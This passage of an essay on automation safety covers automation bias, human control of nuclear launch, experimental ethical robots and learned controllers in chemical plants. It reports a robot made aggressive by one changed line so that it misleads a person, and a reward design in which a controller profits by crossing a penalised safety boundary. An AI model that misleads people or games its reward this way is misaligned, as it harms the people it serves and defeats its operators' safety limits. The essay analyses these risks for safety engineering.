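### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are often poorly prepared to take over from automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches for rare faults and takes control when one occurs. People are bad at watching for rare faults over long periods, and their skill at controlling the process fades without practice. Good decisions also require knowledge of the process's recent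 history, which an operator who has only been watching may not have. Operators tend to have to take over when the process is difficult to control, which requires more skill than they needed before automation, even though lack of practice has left them less skilled.

The first officer on flight 610 faced one part of this problem when he took over an aircraft that had seemed roughly under control, without having felt how much trimming this required. But he took over from the captain, not a machine, and the captain had kept the aircraft level by hand for several minutes, so loss of skill can't be the whole explanation. Bainbridge's argument about missing knowledge fits these crashes better than her argument about lost practice, because pilots could hardly have practised for a fault in a function they had never heard of.

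Regular simulator practice is the obvious remedy, but it works best for faults that someone has thought of. Petrov's crew had trained for missile attacks, but he was better prepared for a false alarm because he had worked on the computer and knew how it could fail. This suggests that operators should learn how their automation fails as well as how to use it.

People may also fail to doubt a machine at all. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than students without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when correct gauges in front of them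 contradicted it. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but Mosier and colleagues had earlier found similar errors among professional pilots.

Instructions can produce the same result without any bias. The BBC reports that the protocol at Serpukhov-15 required officers to base their decision on the computer's readouts, with other observers as a support service. An officer who followed it would have confirmed the alarm.

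People can also make the opposite error and ignore the machine. If only one alarm in a thousand is real, as in the illustrative calculation, an officer who dismisses every alarm will be right 999 times and will learn to dismiss the real one too. Always distrusting the machine is therefore no safer than always trusting it. This is another reason to put effort into independent confirmation, which lets the officer judge each alarm separately.

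### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that militaries have used rule-based automation in nuclear operations for decades, and they see good reasons for some of it. Automation can process warning data quickly, relay orders reliably when communications are damaged, and give leaders more time in a crisis. A government might also automate its forces so that a few trusted people can control them, especially if it fears a coup.

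Horowitz and colleagues are more worried about automation that replaces judgement. Rules work poorly in situations their designers did not anticipate, and a complicated warning system can be so opaque that its users defer to it instead of using their own judgement. With machine learning, an opponent may also deceive a trained network with false data or corrupt the data it learns from. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues considered machine-learning systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. They expected countries that doubted their weapons would survive a first strike to be the most willing to accept the risk.

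Such a country has a serious argument for automating its response. An enemy that believes a surprise attack could kill the leaders before they give an order may be tempted to try one, and a guaranteed response would remove the temptation. But the low base rate of real attacks is a strong reason not to connect a warning system directly to the missiles. With the illustrative figures, such a machine would launch at a false alarm after about three years on average, while a real attack would come once in 2,700 years. Requiring radar confirmation would make mistaken launches much rarer, barring a common-cause failure like the one at Forsmark. A country can also protect its ability to retaliate without automating it, for example by hiding missiles in submarines, so that its leaders don't need to decide within minutes.

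Some nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

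These promises are political, and other countries can do little to check them. They also leave open how much a human in the loop can do. In a 2008 article excerpted by Bright Star Sound, Blair wrote that American warning crews had three minutes to assess whether an attack was real. Strategic Command might then have as little as 30 seconds to brief the president, who would have at most 12 minutes to choose a response. Wiener's worry about speed therefore applies even when a person decides whether to launch. The president has full authority and a control that works, but very little time or independent evidence. A stronger commitment would rule out launching on the evidence of a single warning system, however reliable its computer rated the alarm.

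## Robots built to foresee harm

People need time and independent evidence to overrule a machine, and in an emergency they may have neither. Another approach is to build machines that need overruling less often because they predict the harm an action could do and choose a different one. Allen, Wallach and Smit called for this in 2006. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, had already argued that designers and operators could be held responsible for past machines, but that future machines would behave in ways nobody fully foresaw, as the combined result of many people's decisions. He compared these future machines to government bureaucracies, which he thought had about as much common sense as computer programs.

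Few people have tried to build such a machine. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations, all of them in laboratories and with very limited ethics.

### A robot that simulates ten seconds ahead

One of the five came from the roboticist Alan Winfield and his co-workers in Bristol. They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014, *Towards an ethical robot*). Robot A had to cross an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres without entering a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a person. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it steered away from obstacles, so A could keep H out of the hole by getting in its way.

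A's ordinary controller could drive it around without help. Alongside it ran what Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine, which went through these steps twice a second:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of both robots.
2. The engine lists about 30 points that A could drive to next.
3. For each point, a simulator works out what would happen to A and H over the next 10 seconds.
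4. An evaluator scores the danger to each robot.
5. A set of safety and ethical rules compares the scores, and the engine passes the weighted options to the ordinary controller, which acts.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 30 possible futures of 10 seconds each.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified case in which a robot and a person both approach a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

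| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into her. Minimizing the total danger would lead to the same action, but only because a collision is fairly mild. If a collision scored 6 for each of them, turning right would total 12. A robot that minimized the total would then stand still and let her fall, whereas a robot following the actual rule would still save her.

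A avoided the hole every time when no other robot was in the arena. When H was there, A left its course every time to head H off, then went on to its goal. The team then added a second stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that over 33 runs, A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14.

A usually had time to save one of them, but Winfield found from the videos that it sometimes "dithers", starting towards one robot and then turning to the other. One change of direction can mean that it saves neither. Suppose, with invented figures, that H and H2 are each 4 seconds away from A in opposite directions and will reach the hole in 6 seconds. If A drives towards H for 1.5 seconds and then turns round, it needs another 5.5 seconds to reach H2. That takes 7 seconds in total, and both robots will have reached the hole by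 then.

The team had deliberately given A no rule for choosing between the two, partly because Winfield thought ethicists should write such a rule. But these failures had little to do with ethics. Any rule would have helped, even a coin toss, if A had then stuck to the result. The gap between the household thermostat's two switching temperatures similarly keeps it from constantly turning the heating on and off.

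A robot with no rule for choosing between two people can still protect one better than the other. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a program on a grid of 25 squares and used a model checker, software that examines every possible run of a program. They proved that neither person ever fell into the hole if the robot detected the danger to that person and had a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. The first person was safe in every run, but the second was not. Nobody had planned this difference, which arose because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and that happened to put the hole between it and the second person.

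### What the designers have to supply

Robot A succeeded every time with robot H, the only stand-in for a person, which shows that it predicted H correctly. But the same team had programmed both robots, and a real person might step around A and fall in anyway. The team had also programmed the map in advance, so A could not respond to changes in its surroundings.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later version that used two humanoid Nao robots. Its model of a person has four assumptions: she walks in a straight line to her goal, her danger depends on how near she is to one hazardous spot, she stops if the robot comes within half a metre, and she prefers the robot to follow her orders. In four experiments, the robot kept itself out of danger, walked into danger when ordered to, blocked the other robot's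 way to the hazard, and delayed following an order until it had blocked the other robot.

Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part to build, but that it needs to be only as complex as the robot and its job. This is reasonable for a robot that does one job in one kind of place, but it means the robot can foresee only the harms that somebody has put into its simulator.

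Simulation could have saved the batch in Kletz's reactor. A program that simulated the next ten minutes with the cooling water held at its low initial flow would have predicted the overheating, if it included the heat of the reaction. But at Taum Sauk, the simulation would have started from a water level reading four feet too low and predicted no overflow. The Cruise taxi would have simulated pulling over with nobody under the car. Simulation adds factual understanding, but it starts from the same measurements and assumptions as the controller it is meant to improve.

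### A principle learned from ethicists

Winfield's robot scored only danger, but many decisions involve conflicting duties. Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson studied one such decision, how to respond when a patient refuses to take her medicine. Their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* describes a Nao robot that brings the patient her medicine, reminds her to take it and can e-mail her doctor if she doesn't. The robot has to balance three duties: preventing harm, making sure she gets the benefit of the medicine, and respecting her right to decide for herself. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, because each holds unless a stronger duty overrides it.

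The Andersons used a learning program to derive the rule for settling conflicts between duties from cases on which ethicists agreed. The cases involved a similar dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept this or try again to change her mind. Each option had a whole-number score from −2 (a severe violation) to +2 for how well it satisfied each duty. The program started from the hypothesis that every option was better than every other, then added conditions until the hypothesis matched all the ethicists' answers and did not match the reverse of any of them. From four of the dilemma's 18 possible cases, the program learned a principle that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14.

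The robot's version of the principle is to challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. A harm score of −1 is enough for a challenge, but the benefit score has to reach −2.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a patient refuses a pill at noon. Her doctor has told the robot that within eight hours, missing the pill could do her considerable harm (level 2) and lose her some benefit (level 1). If both build up steadily, by four o'clock the harm reaches level 1, while the lost benefit is only half a level, which counts as 0.

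| Duty at 4 p.m. | E-mail the doctor | Don't e-mail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Provide benefit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect her decision | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The differences add up to zero, so a robot that only added them would have no reason to choose either action. The learned principle breaks the tie because it lets any failure to prevent harm override her decision, so the robot e-mails the doctor. If the doctor had entered "some" harm instead of "considerable", the robot would have waited until eight. If no harm and only some benefit were at stake, it would never have sent the e-mail.

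The Andersons' robot was given subtler values than Winfield's but foresees less, because the doctor supplies every fact about the harm. If the pharmacy had put the wrong pills in the bottle, the robot would have pressed the patient to take them. Getting all 14 cases right is also a modest result, since they all involve the same two choices and the same three duties.

The Andersons later tested a broader system, GenEth, by asking five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions. Winfield and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and that the most contested subject was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma the Andersons had started with. The Andersons think machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. That seems right, but a machine that follows this rule has to recognize such cases, and their method doesn't teach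 it to.

### Whether safety needs a moral machine

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine the usual reasons for giving machines moral reasoning. These include preventing harm, winning public trust, preventing immoral use, reasoning better than people do, and learning more about human morality. They doubt that a machine has to be a moral agent to be safe. Many earlier cases support them, since a gate switch, a spillway or a better trip setting would have prevented harm without any moral reasoning. Even in Winfield's experiment, a fence around the hole would probably have saved both H and H2 in all 33 runs.

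A related objection is that the robots built so far are only somewhat safer, not ethical. Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a child who is looking at her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Stopping her keeps her safe, but they argue that it is also a moral act because of the intention behind it. They grant that robots have no intentions, but their designers do, and the robot puts the designers' good intentions into practice. This argument would also make a fence ethical, because a fence puts its designers' good intentions into practice too.

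A better argument for the robot is that it could deal with dangers nobody has fenced off, but it would have to detect them first, which A could not do.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons argue that machines that act on their own already exist or soon will, and that these machines will have no ethical constraints unless people insist on them. They also think the critics focus too much on life-and-death dilemmas, when many ethical decisions are as ordinary as reminding someone to take medication. This seems a fair defence of their own robot but a weaker defence of the claim about safety, because the most dangerous machines often have the least to decide.

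They add that evolution has made people favour themselves and their own group, and that engineers could design machines without this bias. But a machine can acquire a similar bias without evolution. The inverters at Forsmark protected themselves first because of how people had set them.

Other philosophers doubt that a machine could be a moral agent, however well it behaved. *Moral zombies* argues that engineers may never build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent, which is one of its replies to the functionalist view that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* presents an objection from virtue ethics, that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons and machines lack the experience this requires, even if their behaviour looks identical.

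When a robot stops someone from falling into a hole, the reason it acted makes no difference to her, but it affects what the robot does next. A robot that responds only to the bright jackets people usually wear will fail to protect somebody in a grey coat, and nobody may discover the flaw until that happens.

### One changed line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) worry instead that a robot able to protect people is also well equipped to hurt them. They again used two Naos, one standing in for a person, in a game with two buttons. One button earned a reward and the other brought a penalty, and only the helper robot had information about which was which. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and it assumed the person would go wherever it pointed.

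The program scored each predicted outcome by how far from the wrong button each player would end up. For a final distance of $d$ metres, the score was

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

which is about 0.08 at the wrong button and very close to 1 anywhere more than a metre away. The ethical robot chose the action with the highest score for the person. When she headed for the wrong button it pointed to the correct one, and otherwise it left her alone.

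Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line. When the robot used its own score in place of hers, it became competitive and walked to the correct button itself, whatever she was doing. When it used her score with a minus sign, it became aggressive. Suppose that the person is heading for the correct button and that the buttons are 2 metres apart:

| Robot's action | Score in ethical version | Score in aggressive version |
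|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The ethical version does nothing. The aggressive version points to the wrong button and makes her lose, although it gains nothing by this.

Both versions of the robot have the same information, so more factual understanding would make the aggressive one better at causing harm, not safer. The aggressive robot also comes closer to malice than the arm at Akashi did, because it represents a person and her loss and selects the action that causes that loss. It still lacks the beliefs about its own beliefs and desires that Dennett requires for moral responsibility. Vanderelst and Winfield think malice is probably limited to humans and great apes.

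They are mainly concerned about unscrupulous manufacturers and hackers, but a protective robot could also become aggressive by accident. At Taum Sauk, somebody misspelt the name of a signal in the pump program. A misplaced minus sign is just as easy to type, and it could cause this change.

One possible safeguard is to make the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and keep it from running if they don't match. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this feasible but doubt that it would stop a determined designer or hacker. They still favour ethical robots, and conclude that preventing misuse requires laws, with people remaining responsible for what robots do.

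This is a good reason for regulation but a fairly weak one against ethical robots, because companies will want robots that can predict people's behavior anyway, if only to sell people things. But the experiment suggests that designers shouldn't give a robot a more detailed model of people than its job requires. A robot that predicts only where someone is walking can do less damage with a reversed sign than one that also predicts what frightens them.

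### Six strategies and their costs

Wallach and Allen (2008) listed six ways to keep robots from harming people and estimated how likely each was to succeed.

| Strategy | Their estimate | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep robots out of situations where nobody can predict the consequences of their choices | Extremely low | Developers would have to stop work on more capable robots |
| Give them no dangerous weapons | Too late | Armed forces would give up machines that could replace soldiers at risk |
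| Program them with rules, such as Asimov's laws | Moderate | Rules conflict, and applying them requires an understanding of the situation |
| Program them with one principle, such as the greatest good | Moderate | The robot needs enormous knowledge, time and computing power |
| Educate them like children | Promising | It depends on breakthroughs in machine learning |
| Give them empathy, emotions and the ability to read social cues | Helps the previous three | It cannot ensure safety alone |

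They are pessimistic about the first strategy because they treat it as a policy for all robots. They point out that engineers already build systems whose actions they can't always predict, and that customers want machines that can do more. But the strategy often works for a single machine, such as Danielson's lift or the Soviet warning computers, which could not launch anything. It does make machines less useful. For example, a taxi that never had to make a choice that could hurt somebody would have to run on its own track.

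Wallach and Allen mention a semi-autonomous cannon that killed 9 South African soldiers and wounded 14 in October 2007. They thought it might still be possible to restrict which weapons robots carry and where they use them. They also give the example of a robot that must prevent harm and sees a surgeon holding a knife over a patient. The robot needs to know what surgery is to apply its rule correctly. Relying on a single principle causes similar problems. Killing one healthy person in a doctor's waiting room to provide organs for five others might produce the greatest good on a simple count, but almost nobody would accept it.

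Rules were expected to work in very limited settings, and Winfield's robot is a good example. Its rule can be stated in two sentences because its world contains only robots and a hole.

### Moral competence or moral talk

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have since brought something like the fifth strategy much closer. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, including a lot about right and wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a researcher who builds ethics tests for models, says that earlier systems did so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless. This changed with instruction-tuning, which trains models to follow requests.

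A model that gives good moral answers may just be repeating what people tend to write. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, makes this its central problem. It defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Suppose two models both advise a doctor not to lie to a patient. One considers how the lie would affect the patient, while the other has only learned that people disapprove of the word "lie". The second may also condemn someone for lying to keep a surprise party secret.

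*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three difficulties that Haas and colleagues identify. The facsimile problem is that testers can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data. Moral multidimensionality means that a good decision depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Pluralism means that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints and may have no stable one of its own.

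Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. For example, a tester could give a model the familiar story of the runaway train but leave the second track empty. If the model still discussed whether to sacrifice one person to save five, it would be repeating the usual discussion. An article from UAB, a co-author's university, mentions organ transplant allocation as a use for which people should first settle whether the model is competent.

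In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests use ready-made stories that point out the morally important features, and check only the verdict. Their tests score five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognizing when information is missing. On standard stories, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. On new stories that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

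The second result is probably more relevant to machines that control things, because nobody in a control room points out which alarm matters. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The scoring also depends on experts' opinions of what is relevant.

Other researchers avoid relying on such opinions by testing whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses the probabilities models assign to their answers to test for transitivity, which means that a model that puts care above honesty, and honesty above loyalty, should also put care above loyalty. If it puts loyalty above care, its preferences are circular, and it has no ranking for anyone to approve or correct. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also tests for such structural conditions before asking which values a model ought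 to have. It concludes that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, meaning a dependable match between their behaviour and a chosen set of values.

Passing such a consistency test proves little about morality, though failing it is a bad sign. The aggressive robot in the button game would pass, because reversing the sign of every score reverses the ranking without making it inconsistent. People often have inconsistent values and still behave decently. Consistency is more useful as evidence that a model will continue to act as it did in testing.

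According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues use a less demanding definition, based on what a model's answers depend on. This definition is more practical because it helps predict what the model will do in new situations.

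## Learned controllers and language models in industrial plants

Some chemical plants now use AI programs to move valves. Unlike language models, these programs learn only from numbers, such as temperatures, liquid levels and steam use. They can do jobs that used to need a skilled operator, but they contain no written rules that an engineer could read to predict when they will go wrong.

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, distinguishes three ways of using AI in a plant. The AI may suggest a setting, such as a target temperature, and leave the decision to an operator. It may set the target itself, while conventional automation works out how to reach it. Or it may move the valves directly.

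Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) included an example of the first kind in the case descriptions it published in 2021. A program from the engineering company JGC predicts how fast pipes are corroding, and maintenance engineers decide what to do. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at Yokogawa, recalls that a couple of years earlier customers mostly wanted this sort of advice. Some have since moved to direct control, though he thinks the industry has good reason to be cautious. A project typically takes one to two years.

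In one of the newest cases of direct control, several learned programs jointly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This step uses a liquid called amine to absorb carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is lethal, from natural gas. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions, though these are early results and the companies were still evaluating the system. Amine and steam also provide the margin that keeps hydrogen sulphide out of the product, so a program that saves them needs an equally firm limit on hydrogen sulphide in the gas that leaves the plant.

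### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR during the first test and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. (Nearly everything published about it comes from the plant's owners or from Yokogawa, which sells the controller.)

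The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant provides some of the heat, and steam provides the rest. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a cold night can upset the column. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional automation had not managed to do. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, they adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, day and night.

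Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Trying things at random on a real column would be dangerous, so the program practised on a simulator. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, by a Yokogawa vice president, reports about 30 practice trials. FDMA lists the program's inputs as process data such as the feed to the column, temperatures and the amount of product, and Gopalakrishnan adds the outdoor temperature.

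The companies don't give the reward formula, but their accounts show that it mainly rewards a steady level, good product and low steam use. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose university developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls reward design the key to the method in a statement published by Yokogawa (2023). Gopalakrishnan says the program also receives a "punishment", a coded penalty that grows as the process moves further from its target.

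The engineers then compared the program's choices with past records and live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. When the engineers found the program's behaviour hard to explain, they sent it back for more training. They let it move the valves itself only after these steps, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It ran the column for 35 days with no manual takeover and no substandard product, and stopped because the plant was due for its annual maintenance.

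The program has been in use for more than four years. Over the first year, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the program keeps the level within 5% of its target, but staff would like it within 2%.

The plant kept its existing protection throughout. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a conference covered by Control Global that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed limits restrict what the program can do to the valves, and operators can switch it off. The ordinary alarms, emergency shutdown and fire protection systems still work, as do the interlocks, which block or stop an action when conditions are unsafe.

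This arrangement is sensible, and it avoids the worst features of Taum Sauk, where the backup was mounted too high to work. But if the program and the level trip shared a gauge, both would be exposed to a common-cause failure. The companies' accounts describe the protective systems but not which instruments those systems share with the program.

### What the reward leaves out

A simple formula shows how a learned controller can ignore a danger. Suppose that the reward for each adjustment is

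$$r = -(e + s)$$

where $e$ is the level's distance from its target in percentage points and $s$ is steam use in tonnes an hour. (All the figures here are invented.) Setting A keeps the level within 1 point and uses 5 tonnes of steam, for a reward of −6. Setting B lets the level stray by 2 points but uses only 3 tonnes, for a reward of −5. The program learns to choose B.

Now suppose that setting B sends more hot liquid through a heat exchanger. A sound exchanger can handle this, but a corroded one may burst. The formula has no term for bursting, so B still scores −5 and A still scores −6. The program therefore chooses B whether or not the exchanger is corroded, without weighing the danger.

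The obvious correction is to add a large penalty:

$$r = -(e + s + 1000h)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the exchanger bursts and 0 if it doesn't. This alone changes nothing if every exchanger in the simulator is sound. Then $h$ is 0 in every practice trial, B still earns −5, and the program learns exactly what it learned before.

Suppose the engineers add corroded exchangers to the simulator, and setting B causes a burst in one trial out of 100. The average reward for B falls to −15, so the program switches to A. But without a measurement of corrosion, it can't tell sound exchangers from corroded ones, so it uses A on all of them and wastes steam on the sound ones. It can use B on sound exchangers and A on corroded ones only if the engineers also supply that measurement.

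A learned controller can respond to a hazard as it arises only if the hazard affects the reward, occurs in training and shows up in the inputs. If the hazard is missing only from the inputs, the controller can still learn to be cautious all the time, much as an engineer might set a lower limit to allow for things no sensor measures.

A controller that learns in fewer trials is less likely to encounter a rare danger by chance during training. A danger that arises in one trial out of 100 has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 trials. Engineers can deliberately include the danger only if they have thought of it, and in that case they could often write a fixed rule for it too.

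Gopalakrishnan describes the boundaries in the reward as ones the program cannot cross, but a penalty only lowers the program's score for crossing them. If a program loses 50 points once for leaving a safe range but saves 1 point at every adjustment while outside it, a program that makes 96 adjustments a day gains by leaving. The fixed limits at Yokkaichi are better in this respect, because no saving in steam can outweigh them.

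Even fixed limits have gaps, because they restrict valve positions, not what happens in the column. Two valves can each be within their permitted range and together slowly overfill a vessel. A trip triggered by the vessel's level would stop this whatever the cause, which is why the independent systems matter more than the quality of the training.

### Testing a controller with no rule to read

The fault rule in Kletz's reactor could be stated in one sentence, so anyone could have worked out its effects without running the plant. A learned controller's behaviour is stored in a large set of numbers adjusted by training, which contains no readable rule such as "if the oil is low, hold the valves". To find out what the controller will do in a situation, engineers have to test it in that situation or a simulation of it.

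Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the advantages of its algorithm, but the operators' experience suggests that this has limits. During the 35-day test, several of them phoned a manager to ask whether they should stop the program, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had good reason to be nervous, since in the preceding six months operators had entered only the recommendations they accepted, and the strangest ones may never have been tried on the column. The moves turned out well, and staff now say they learn from them. But an operator can't tell from a move's strangeness whether it is clever or wrong.

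Checking against past records has a similar weakness. FDMA describes a test on a year of real data from the column. Such records show what happened after the operators' actions. Engineers can use them to see what the program would have done instead, but they still need the simulator to predict how the column would have responded.

A year is also short for rare events. Something that happens on average once in ten years has about a 10% chance of turning up in a given year's data, and about a 1% chance of happening during a 35-day trial. Even four years without trouble prove less than one might think. If dangerous failures happened at random at a rate of 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years:

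$$e^{-0.75 \times 4} \approx 0.05$$

The record therefore rules out frequent failures but cannot show that failures are rare enough for a hazardous facility. Suppose the program did cause a dangerous condition every 16 months, and an independent trip failed to stop one in 100 of them. The trip would then reduce accidents from one every 16 months to about one every 133 years.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes experiments in which the experimenters chose disturbances that would make a program fail as it learned, rather than adding them at random. This exposed failures that random testing would almost never have found. If a failure needs three particular disturbances at once, each with a 1% chance, random testing will produce it about once in a million attempts, while choosing the disturbances deliberately can produce it much sooner. Williams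 and Yampolskiy consider such training useful but point out that it doesn't cover every possible input.

Margetts's questions for fixed programs would be a good place to start such a search. Engineers could run the simulator while feeding the learned controller a level reading that is zero, at full scale or drifting, at every stage of operation. With 20 inputs, 4 kinds of fault and 50 operating conditions (more invented figures), they would need 4,000 runs, which a computer can do unattended. But the simulator could not reveal a reaction that its developers believed impossible, as everyone at Moerdijk did.

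Another safeguard is for the program to report when conditions fall outside its training. FDMA describes a controller by the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks that has to do this. The designers aim to limit how often it wrongly classes unfamiliar conditions as familiar. They are right to worry about this error, but it is hard to prevent. A controller may have been trained on hot weather and on a high feed rate but never on both together, and checking each quantity separately would not reveal the unfamiliar combination. The controller also cannot recognize conditions as unfamiliar if no sensor measures them.

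### Whether to let it keep learning

The controller at Yokkaichi seems to have been a fixed one that engineers replaced from time to time, although some descriptions suggest that it improves as it works. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on a simulator, testing it and then installing it, and lists as a strength that the model resumed work after a shutdown without retraining. Yet the same paper compares the controller to an engineer who never sleeps and is "constantly learning", and calls reinforcement learning a way to adjust decisions "without a rulebook".

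The evidence for that strength is less clear than it looks. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during maintenance, which Matsubara takes as a sign of robustness. Yokogawa later said that a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Both statements may be true if the old model would have worked but the engineers preferred a better one, or if the first statement refers to a later shutdown. But the performance of a model that engineers replaced after the maintenance can't be evidence that it would have kept working.

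A fixed controller goes out of date when the plant changes. At Taum Sauk, the limit stayed the same as the wall sank, and a learned controller may likewise keep applying what it learned in a simulator of the plant as it used to be. Letting the controller keep learning would deal with this, but a controller that keeps adjusting can become unstable. Williams and Yampolskiy recount how engineers in the 1970s and 1980s found that adaptive controllers, which continually re-estimate how the process responds, could run smoothly for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate, which the engineers called "bursting".

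It happens because steady operation provides too little information. Suppose the controller represents the process as

$$y = a + bu$$

where $u$ is the valve setting and $y$ is the result, and the true values of $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If the valve stays at 1, the result stays at 2. The estimates $a = 3$ and $b = -1$ fit these data just as well, so small errors can gradually carry the controller from the right values to the wrong ones without any visible sign. When it next needs to raise the result, it closes the valve, because it has $b$ as negative, and the result falls. The swings that follow supply the missing information, the estimates recover and the process calms down.

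In a chemical plant, the swings could do damage before they stopped on their own. Retraining offline and testing each new version, as the companies did at Yokkaichi, seems safer, but it requires someone to notice when the plant has changed, which nobody did at Moerdijk.

People's behaviour also changes through what Williams and Yampolskiy call "practical drift", in which staff slowly depart from written procedures because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. After four years of smooth running, staff might postpone tests of a trip that never seems to be needed. Smooth running also affects the fallback to manual control. Staff at Yokkaichi said they had no worries about the AI because they could always stop it and return to normal operation, but for this column that meant adjusting two valves by hand about 35,000 times a year. After four years, operators have missed about 140,000 chances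 to practise, and JSR gave the shortage of experienced staff as one of its reasons for trying AI. Bainbridge's warning about lost skill applies better here than to the pilots of flight 610.

The column's slow pace partly makes up for this. Operators had time to think and to phone a manager, so the conditions for overruling a machine were much better than in a cockpit.

### Would broad knowledge prevent narrow responses?

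A language model draws on much wider knowledge than a column controller. Its training data includes chemistry textbooks, manuals and probably accident reports, and it can connect things that no programmer linked. A good model would very probably advise against holding the cooling water flow constant if it were told that a batch reactor had just received its catalyst and that a gearbox was low on oil. If it were given a night's data from Taum Sauk, it might well point out that two pumps had run for 20 minutes and hardly raised the water level.

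This would be a real improvement on a fixed response, but it depends on what people tell the model. The model can't connect the oil alarm with the catalyst if it receives only the alarm. It may also receive too much information, since a control room during an emergency is full of the kind of irrelevant detail that lowered models' scores in Kilov and colleagues' tests.

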